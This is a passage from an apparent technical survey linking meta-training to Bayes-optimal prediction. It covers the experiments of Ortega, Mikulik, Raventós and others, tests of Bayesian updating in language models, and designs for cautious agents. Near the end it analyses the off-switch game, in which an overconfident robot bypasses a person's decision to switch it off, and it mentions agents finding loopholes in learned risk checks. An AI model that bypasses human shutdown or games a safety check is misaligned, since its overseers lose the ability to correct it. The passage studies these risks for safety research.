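Ortega and colleagues trained a network of only 20 LSTM units on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Like the ideal bandit player, the ideal predictor needs to remember only counts, in this case of heads and tails. Its possible memory states therefore form a grid, in which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. When they projected the network's memory onto two dimensions, the result looked much like this grid.

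The prior comes entirely from the mix of training tasks. After ten heads in a row, a network trained on the coins above should forecast heads with probability 11/12, or about 92%. If half of the training coins had two heads, the right forecast would be 99.3%. Choosing the tasks specifies a prior, even when the tasks are too complicated for anyone to state it as a formula.

### From forecasts to actions

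If a network chooses actions and is trained to maximize its average return over tasks drawn from P(θ), its training objective is the same quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent with prior P(θ) maximizes. The network doesn't know which task it faces, so it can get a higher return only by using its early actions to learn about the task and its later ones to exploit what it has learned. The best network balances exploration and exploitation exactly as a Bayes-optimal bandit player does.

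This result requires a lot of data. In the earlier example with two pulls left, trying the new lever was better by only about 0.005, while the reward from two pulls typically varies by about 0.7 from game to game. A learner that only compared average rewards would need tens of thousands of games that reach this situation to tell which choice is better. Ortega and colleagues warn that meta-training can need very large amounts of data for this reason, even though the trained network learns each new task quickly.

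Meta-training predates the theory behind it. In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues called it RL², because a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a network that then uses its memory to act as a fast one. Jane Wang and colleagues described the same idea that year in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Ortega and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns the way through a maze if it trains only in that maze, but learns how to explore new mazes if it trains in many.

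They also describe a second way to train agents, using an expert that knows the best action for each task. The network chooses its own actions, and the log loss compares its choices with the expert's. The network's history records its own actions because the expert's would reveal the task. The ideal result is Thompson sampling, in which the network chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one.

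Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal. Suppose one pull remains, the left lever is known to pay 55% of the time, and the right lever's rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The right lever is better with probability 0.45, so a Thompson sampler pulls it 45% of the time and wins with probability 0.5275. The Bayes-optimal player pulls the left lever and wins with probability 0.55.

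Decision-pretrained transformers, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, closely resemble the expert-trained agent. Each reads a record of play in an unfamiliar task and learns to predict the best action there, so an ideally trained one would also use Thompson sampling.

### Comparing trained networks with the ideal

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on several tasks besides the two-lever game with uniform payout rates. In the ten prediction tasks, the network forecast coin tosses, draws from three categories, waiting times or normally distributed numbers, with two or three priors for each. Two of the four bandit tasks had normally distributed rewards.

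The measure for the prediction tasks was the KL divergence between the ideal forecast and the network's, summed over the 20 steps of an episode. For the bandit tasks, only the rewards were compared, because several policies can be equally good. The tests used 500 episodes per task and ten separately trained networks, and the networks were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal agents on these measures.

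The small network that translated between the two agents' memories was part of a test of whether they compute in the same way. The test uses a concept from computer science called simulation. Machine A simulates machine B if some translation turns B's memory states into A's, so that both machines stay in step on the same inputs and give the same outputs. The test had four steps:

1. Feed the same history to the network and the ideal agent.
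2. Reduce the network's memory to the two to four dimensions in which it varies most, matching the size of the ideal agent's memory.
3. Train the translator on 500 episodes, in each direction, and test it on 500 new ones.
4. Put the translated memory into the other agent and compare the outputs.

The ideal agent simulated the trained networks well, so a network's behaviour depended on its history almost entirely through the ideal agent's summary of it. The reverse simulation was less reliable: the networks' outputs sometimes changed noticeably when they ran on memories translated from the ideal agent's summaries. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. If heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to different memory states, no translation from the ideal agent's counts of heads and tails can reproduce both, and the log loss doesn't penalize a network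 for keeping them separate. The test may also have contributed to the failure, because in the bandit tasks it set up to 510 of the memory's 512 dimensions to their average values, which may have put the network into states it never normally enters.

The third result is that ten networks with different random starting parameters behaved differently at first, then all converged towards the ideal agent, improving at different times on different parts of the episode. Mikulik and colleagues describe Bayes-optimal behaviour as a fixed point of training. For prediction, this follows from the derivation, since the average gradient is zero where the loss is lowest. In the experiment, training also got close to that point from every start they tried, which is assumed in the theory but not proved. In the bandit tasks, the added reward for random choices slightly shifts the optimum, so the fixed point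 there is only approximately Bayes-optimal.

### Tables and random programs as training tasks

A task can also be an entire dataset. Samuel Müller and colleagues meta-trained transformers, which they called prior-fitted networks, on synthetic datasets to predict the label of one example from other labelled examples. TabPFN applies this method to tables, such as medical records with a diagnosis column, and predicts missing labels in a real table without further training. The derivation still holds, but the program that generates the synthetic tables now defines the prior, so the predictions are Bayesian only for tables like those.

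In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used the broadest possible set of tasks, all computer programs. If a computer reads random bits as its program, it runs a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^−ℓ, which is that program's weight in Solomonoff's prior. Sampling from the prior is therefore easy, although computing its forecasts is impossible. Because programs can run forever, Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps. They also limited each program to 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions and trained each network for 500,000 updates on batches of 128 sequences.

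They also trained separate networks on two simpler sources, and the largest transformer did well on all three:

| Training data | Comparison | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that depend on a varying number of earlier bits | Exact Bayesian predictor | Matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | Other architectures | Clearly the best |
| Outputs of random programs | Loose upper limit on the ideal loss | Beat the limit |

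The first row is the strongest evidence because the exact answer is known. The limit in the third row comes from the length of the program that produced each sequence. A Solomonoff predictor's total loss on the output of a 100-bit program is at most about 100 bits, but it can be much lower if many other programs print the same output. The networks beat the limit, so they learned a lot about the programs, but they may still be far from Solomonoff's predictor. Training on random programs also improved accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, but only slightly.

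The models generalized poorly to longer sequences. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. As in Mikulik and colleagues' longer games, only inductive bias determines behaviour beyond the training length, and these sequences exceeded it by much more.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from context could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low log loss doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length. A model can predict text well by learning its statistical regularities. The objection is correct for language models, whose training text doesn't come from random programs. It is weaker for the networks in the third row, because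 the derivation ties the lowest possible loss to that weighting. But the lowest possible loss is unknown, so nobody can tell how close those networks came to it.

Language models also differ from these experiments because nobody designs their distribution of tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise anyway, even from a single endless stream of data. A learner whose memory has finitely many states returns to some state again and again, and the stretches between these returns work like separate tasks, each with its own hidden starting point. Ortega and colleagues note that designers can't easily control what a network learns this way, and they call its possible side effects an open problem for AI safety.

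### What imperfect training costs

The derivation requires a network with enough capacity and memory to represent the ideal predictor, training that reaches the minimum, and test tasks from the training distribution. How much capacity and memory the network needs depends heavily on the task. After 20 coin tosses, a predictor that needs only the number of heads has 21 cases to distinguish, while one that needs the full history has about a million, and that number doubles with each toss. For Mikulik and colleagues' networks without an LSTM, making the window of recent steps as long as the episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off below that of the LSTM.

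Training never quite reaches the minimum loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the extra error of a predictor whose expected loss is η bits per sequence above that minimum. Error here is the squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over the whole sequence. Averaged over the training tasks, imperfect training adds at most 0.69η to the ideal predictor's error, or about 0.007 when η = 0.01.

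On a single rare task, however, the approximate predictor can do much worse than the ideal one. If the task makes up a share w of the training distribution, the ideal predictor's error on it is at most log₂(1/w), up to a constant. The approximate predictor's error can be larger by about η/w. For a task with a share of one in a million and η = 0.01, the ideal predictor's bound is about 20, and the approximate predictor's extra error can be about 10,000.

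This is because rare failures hardly affect the loss. Suppose the first few bits of a sequence identify the rare task, but the network treats every later bit as a coin toss. This adds at most one bit of loss per step, in one sequence out of a million. Even over all 256 steps, the average loss rises by less than 0.0003 bits per sequence, which is too small to see on a training curve.

Li and Teng propose making the task more common in training. If it makes up 1% of the training sequences and the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the new minimum, the bound on its error falls from about 10,000 to about 8, ignoring constants. More generally, under the same theorem, if no task is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the extra error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. The theorem gives no guarantee for a task that never appeared in training, because no finite C exists.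 Li and Teng's results also don't cover test sequences longer than the training ones, the case in which Grau-Moya's transformers failed. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they say they have checked.

### Training an agent to be cautious

Even perfect meta-training may not produce the agent a designer wants. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only its average return, so it is indifferent between a sure payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1. It also treats estimated odds the same as known odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) changes the training experience to make meta-training produce agents that are sensitive to either risk or uncertainty about the odds.

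Economists use "risk" for the first kind of uncertainty, where the odds are known, and "ambiguity" for the second, where they aren't. The second urn in the Ellsberg paradox is an example of ambiguity, and an agent that follows the maxmin rule is averse to it.

To make an agent sensitive to risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues let the training environment anticipate its actions. If another agent in the environment foresees the agent's plans and helps them succeed, the agent learns to take risks. An environment that works against the agent should make it cautious. For example, suppose a lever pays 2 half of the time and a safe option always pays 0.9. If the environment lowers the lever's chance of paying to 40% whenever the agent is about to pull it, the lever pays only 0.8 on average in training, so the agent learns to take the safe option. It will keep doing so when the chance returns to 50%, giving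 up 0.1 per pull on average for a certain payoff.

To make the agent sensitive to ambiguity, they gave it access to an ensemble of other agents that tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones. The agent learns from experience how to act when the ensemble members disagree. As the ensemble gathers data, its members' predictions converge, and the agent returns to ordinary Bayesian behaviour. In classic decision experiments, agents trained in these ways became sensitive to risk and ambiguity.

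The derivation holds under either change. The agents still learn the best response to their training experience, but that experience no longer matches the world they will act in. The designer has to choose the size of the mismatch, and too large a mismatch produces an agent that turns down good bets. The members of the ensemble can also all be wrong in the same way. If none has seen a particular danger, they may agree that a situation is safe, and the agent then has no signal to make it cautious.

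## Tests of Bayesian behaviour in trained transformers

The derivation from log loss describes a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, which no real transformer does. Experiments are needed to find out how close transformers come. Researchers can compare a small network with the ideal predictor if they generate the training data themselves. For language models, they use artificial problems such as coin flips, or check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

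### Belief states inside a small network

A hidden Markov process emits symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Its three hidden states correspond to what comes next: the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. An observer who joins partway through gives each state a probability of 1/3. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state, and each new symbol x changes them by Bayes' rule:

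η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the current belief, a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another.

If the observer first sees a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 1 and that the random bit comes next, because the fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random bit does so half the time. If a 0 follows, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If the observer instead sees 0 and then 1, the random bit must come next. After either history, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is a 1 with probability 3/4 if the history was "1, 0", and always a 0 if it was "0, 1". An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two histories even though its forecast for the next symbol is the same.

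In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol keeps track of such beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, also has three hidden states but is noisier. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories form a fractal. For every possible input, Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief and recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that come closest to the three probabilities. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal, although the network was never given the hidden states.

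A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data, it still recovered the fractal from the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually as the transformer trained, which matters because an untrained network's memory can contain a lot of information by accident, as Mikulik and colleagues found with their bandit network.

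A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. No single layer represented all of these beliefs well, but the layers together did. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed the differences between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information about later bits beyond what predicting the next bit requires.

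These processes have only three to five states and two or three symbols. Ordinary text would have far more possible hidden states than a layer has values, so a language model could represent its beliefs only in compressed form. The regression shows that the beliefs are present, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes them with anything like Bayes' rule.

### How attention approximates the update

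Bayes' rule works one step at a time, starting each step from the previous belief. An attention layer instead reads all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived a version of the update that fits this constraint. It treats each earlier symbol as if it were the only evidence and adds the resulting corrections:

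belief ≈ P(state) + Σ over earlier symbols of [ P(state | that symbol) − P(state) ]

For the sequence "1, 0" in the example above, this sum gives 2/3 for the fixed 0, 2/3 for the fixed 1 and −1/3 for the random bit. The correct values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The sum rightly favours the first two states, but a probability cannot be negative, so the result needs correcting.

In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activations after the attention step formed a fractal that matched this formula and not the true beliefs. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then turned it into the fractal of the true beliefs. The theory also predicted the weight that attention gives to older symbols. In one version of the process, this weight was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, as predicted. This is better evidence of Bayesian computation than the regression alone, because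 it explains how the network gets from symbols to beliefs.

The approximation can be extremely accurate. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer with 2.68 million parameters that learned a hidden Markov process from sequences of 20 symbols. Up to that length, the uncertainty of its forecasts differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. A transformer of nearly the same size, trained for a comparison of architectures, was off by 0.049 bits, about 650 times as much, so accuracy evidently depends on the details of the setup as well as on the size of the network. These figures compare only uncertainty, and two equally uncertain forecasts can assign different probabilities to the same symbol.

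The evidence from large language models is much more limited. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that production-scale models order some of their internal vectors by how uncertain the forecast is, and interprets this as machinery for Bayesian inference. But a model could sort its states by confidence without updating them correctly. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Such shapes can also appear when several features cover different ranges of one variable, so the study tested whether each candidate helped predict the text and whether altering it changed the model's behaviour. Only one candidate had support from both tests, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

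Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes generating text with a known hidden state. A language model writes natural-looking text while the experimenters subtly steer it in one of eight directions, switching between them according to a Markov process they chose. They can then calculate what a reader should believe about the current direction and look for that belief inside another model.

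### From memorizing tasks to generalizing

A network that has learned the posterior over its training tasks should make predictions as if every new task were one of them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and their noisy weighted sum, and had to predict the sum for new inputs. Raventós and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of M tasks and varied M.

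If only the M training tasks are possible, the Bayesian answer is a weighted average of their weight lists, with each list counted in proportion to exp(−E/0.5), where E is its total squared error on the examples so far. A list whose error is larger by 1 therefore counts about a seventh as much. If any task from the normal distribution is possible, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, which can choose any weights but pulls them towards zero.

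The main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, it matched the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

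Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks, seeing more sequences per task generally made the network rely more on the particular tasks it had seen. Above the threshold, more training moved the network even closer to ridge regression, although this meant a higher training loss than the best possible. Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't explain this, because at intermediate diversity the network did better on new tasks than a predictor that blurs each remembered task by the best possible amount. The threshold grew slowly, doubling to about 65,000 tasks as the number of regression weights rose from 16 to 32, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

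Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumed prior. They describe two Bayesian predictors, a memorizing one whose prior contains only the training tasks and a generalizing one whose prior is the distribution those tasks came from. They found the same two predictors in transformers that learned regression, a classification task, and a game in which the network sees balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next ball.

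They explain the switch as a tradeoff between fit and complexity, much like the one in the free energy formula:

log odds of memorizing over generalizing = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data for each predictor and raising the file sizes to a fitted power. The fitted constants γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates. Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later the reduction in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network starts to memorize. With more tasks, memorizing requires more storage and reduces loss by less, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty and halving the reduction in loss would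 delay the switch by a factor of 16.

With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, including under training conditions left out of the fit. The average R² in regression was 0.97. Some of this success is easy to achieve, since one predictor clearly dominates under most conditions and the formula only has to identify it. But the formula also predicted how the time of the switch grows with the number of tasks, which is a harder test.

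The two groups disagree about whether very long training leads transformers to memorize when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time of a smaller transformer, and the number of tasks it needed to generalize stayed between 2,048 and 4,096. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, and their formula implies that the switch to memorizing may come extremely late. The predicted time can exceed any feasible training run, so the disagreement may make little difference in practice. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks have a smaller complexity penalty and memorize more, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that the larger transformer needed more tasks before it generalized.

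### Implicit inference in language models

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that language models learn from the examples in a prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. Documents tend to stay coherent over long stretches, so a model that predicts text well has to infer hidden features such as topic and format from the opening lines. If a prompt lists English sentences with their French translations, the model infers the kind of document and continues it. The training text supplies the prior over kinds of document. The account is plausible, but it cannot be checked against an exact posterior on web text, because that posterior is unknown.

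Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked instead for the martingale property, which Bayesian forecasts must have whenever the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses. The forecast for the next toss must equal the forecast for a later one, averaged over the imagined tosses in between, because imagined tosses add no information. Suppose a player who counts results, as the ideal bandit player does, has 6 heads and 4 tails and so forecasts heads with probability 0.6. One more head would raise the forecast to 7/11 and one more tail would lower it to 6/11. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

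Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin tosses and let them continue the sequence. Most of the models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian.

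Those results are dated, since the models are from 2023 or earlier, and the test has weaknesses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out that drawing samples from a model hides the probabilities it assigns. More fundamentally, the test assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. A Bayesian who allowed for coins that change over time could fail the test and still be updating correctly. Passing doesn't prove much either. A model that always forecasts 50% passes, because it behaves like a Bayesian whose prior no evidence can change.

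### Counting coin flips

Coin flips also allow a direct comparison with the exact answer. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before seeing any tosses, all of them favoured heads. Telling them how often the coin lands on heads had little effect on the versions without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing them three actual tosses instead improved the forecasts considerably, but even 100 didn't bring them all the way to the true rate.

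Gupta and colleagues then used sequences of 100 tosses in which the coin's probability of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Exact counting did not fit the models' forecasts well. A rule that multiplies the old counts by a discount γ before adding each new result fitted much better, and in some cases almost perfectly. This discount gives an effective memory of 1/(1 − γ) tosses.

| Model | γ, base version | Tosses remembered | γ, instruction-trained version | Tosses remembered |
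|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

The paper's title makes these models sound more Bayesian than its results suggest. The instruction-trained Llama's forecast moves 53% of the way towards each new result, so a single head raises its forecast of heads from 50% to about 77%. Some forgetting is sensible if the coin's bias might change, but this update rate gives the model an effective memory of about two tosses, which would suit only a coin whose bias changes almost constantly.

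*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin tosses one at a time. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often overshot, moving towards 0 or 100% while the exact forecast stayed moderate. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the overshooting, since it would make forecasts jumpy but right on average.

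Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models use what they infer. In one task, a model reads 50 ratings by someone who belongs to one of four types of film viewer and then predicts that person's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. Having the model predict the rating for the type it judged most likely could help, which suggests that some of the information was present but unused. When models judged who was at fault in a personal conflict, they favoured the person who described it more after talking with that person than after passively reading the same evidence.

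### Calculating the posterior, or learning to

In all these coin-flip tests, the models had to answer immediately, whereas current models can reason at length first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning violate Bayes' rule in twenty questions and in a task called ProteinWorld, and that this considerably hurts their performance. With reasoning, they computed nearly exact posteriors wherever a formula exists and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they handled cases that have no formula, and they recognized those cases without being told.

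This greatly weakens the older negative results for problems that a model identifies as needing calculation. It is evidence that a model can apply Bayes' rule in explicit calculation, but not that its ordinary judgments follow the rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found departures from Bayesian updating in courtroom scenarios for every model it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. The departures persisted when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. One likely difficulty is that the model has to estimate the probability of each piece of evidence, because a court case doesn't supply it.

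Researchers can test a model's posteriors without knowing the correct answer by comparing them with those implied by its own stated priors and likelihoods, but this test can be too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to the implied ones. But in one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite. An infinite ratio implies a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, so agreement reveals little about how the model weighs evidence.

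Training can also teach a language model to update its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model to recommend flights after a few observations. Training on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian model produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, while training on the true answers fell short of this. By the log-loss argument, both methods would lead to the same forecasts with unlimited data. But after seven heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian model outputs a probability of 8/12, whereas the true answer is just "heads" or "tails", which gives much less information about the right forecast. The Bayes-trained model encoded quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and used them to some extent in its recommendations. Transferring these beliefs into the model trained on true answers gave it part of the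 advantage.

### What a match on the training tasks predicts elsewhere

Suppose that every coin in a network's training lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time, and that the network has become a perfect Bayesian on these coins. It then sees a fair coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses. This result is about 800,000 times more likely with the 70% coin than with the 20% coin, so the network forecasts heads with a probability of 70% and is almost certain that it has identified the coin. A generalizing network would forecast 50%. Tests on the training coins would not reveal the problem, because the memorizing network's forecasts are the best possible for those coins.

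Knowing that a network acts like a Bayesian on its training distribution therefore helps predict its behaviour in other situations only if one also knows which prior it has acquired. In the regression experiments, the prior depended on the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the network. Nobody knows how to divide a language model's training text into tasks, let alone count them. A model might also generalize where its training was varied and memorize where it was not, so good results on common problems are weak evidence about rare ones.

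Raventós and colleagues tested generalization only on new linear tasks drawn from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. If the true relationship were curved, ridge regression would still fit a straight line, and a transformer that had learned to imitate it might do the same. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and they describe extending it to new tasks as an important next step.

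## Reward uncertainty in deep networks for cautious agents

A network that memorizes its training data can assign almost all its probability to a wrong forecast about an unfamiliar coin. This mistake is more serious when the network predicts whether an action will be good for people and an agent acts on the prediction. Several designs for cautious agents have the agent act when its uncertainty about what people want is low, and ask or hold back when it is high. The theory behind these designs assumes that the agent has a posterior over rewards or harms. A deep network can only approximate one, and the approximation is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where caution matters most.

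### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is what the user wants and −20 if it isn't. For a cost of 2, the agent can ask the user, who knows the answer, and do nothing if the user says no. If p is the probability of the good case, the two choices are worth:

- Acting: 10p − 20(1 − p)
- Asking: 10p − 2

With a calibrated probability of 60%, acting is worth −2 and asking is worth 4, so the agent asks. An overconfident network that assigns the same action a probability of 95% values acting at 8.5 and asking at 7.5, so the agent acts and does 6 worse on average than if it had asked. Asking beats acting whenever p is below 90%, so the decision depends on whether the network can distinguish a 5% risk from one above 10%.

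Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use similar reasoning to explain why a robot might leave its off switch alone. The robot wants to maximize a person's utility U but doesn't know what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, which lets the person either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

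Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person approves. If the person always decides correctly, waiting removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so Δ is never negative. For the action above, with no cost of asking, Δ is 6 at p = 60%, 1 at 95% and 0 at certainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by having the person approve an action of utility U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10, the person approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. If the robot is 60% sure the action is good, it still prefers to wait for the person's decision. At 95%, waiting is worth 6.8 and acting 8.5, so it bypasses the person. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The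 AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also studies people of limited rationality and finds that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would be useless. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the exact Bayesian posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

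### A reward function as evidence

One way to get the right uncertainty is to treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes rewards for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function's value for lava is arbitrary. The robot asks which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this function for the environments she had in mind:

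P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ are the weights the designer wrote and w are the weights she might have meant. The vector φ̃ counts the terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows w̃, β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) normalizes over the reward functions she could have written. With no lava in training, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. The robot samples weights from the posterior and plans using the worst sampled value of each square. Because some samples give lava a very low reward, the robot goes around it.

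Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that was uncertain about its reward in a gridworld where 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers per square, none of which directly identified lava. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

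A robot using this method plans for the worst, so it will avoid unfamiliar things even when they are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The prior must also give weight to something close to the true reward, which is difficult because the method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features. If the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no such sum would describe what the designer wanted.

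### Planning for plausible bad worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same caution to models of the world. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. In the earlier example, an agent with β = 0.9 and calibrated beliefs of 60% and 40% has to consider the bad case, so it won't act on its own. If its network is overconfident and assigns 95% to the good case, that case alone exceeds β, and the agent acts without considering the bad one.

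Like the agents in the ask-for-help theorems, this one can hand a decision to a mentor. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking, though Cohen and Hutter can't bound how long that takes. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, within a class of events that a computer can recognize with limited resources. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

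1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world. The proof uses a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and c is the twin's prior weight relative to w. No observation can separate the two before E. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the agent's list, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. Leike and Hutter used a similar hypothesis to make AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy, whereas here it prevents catastrophes nobody thought to describe.

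If w is one in a million and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider all but a ten-billionth of its posterior. The theorem doesn't distinguish catastrophes from harmless novelties, so an agent this pessimistic will avoid many of both. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

The same idea can work as a guardrail, a separate check that rejects another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive one from a posterior over theories of the world. They keep a theory if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance that any of the kept theories gives. This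 holds even if the data aren't independent.

The guardrail was tested on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward is too high, representing cases where profit conflicts with safety. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the arms' average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories, and the agent can calculate its posterior exactly. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With middling values, it did about as well as averaging the harm probability over the posterior, but the theorem gives no guarantee at those values. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

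Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to estimate the posterior for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

### Getting uncertainty out of a network

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over the parameters w of a large network, so engineers use substitutes.

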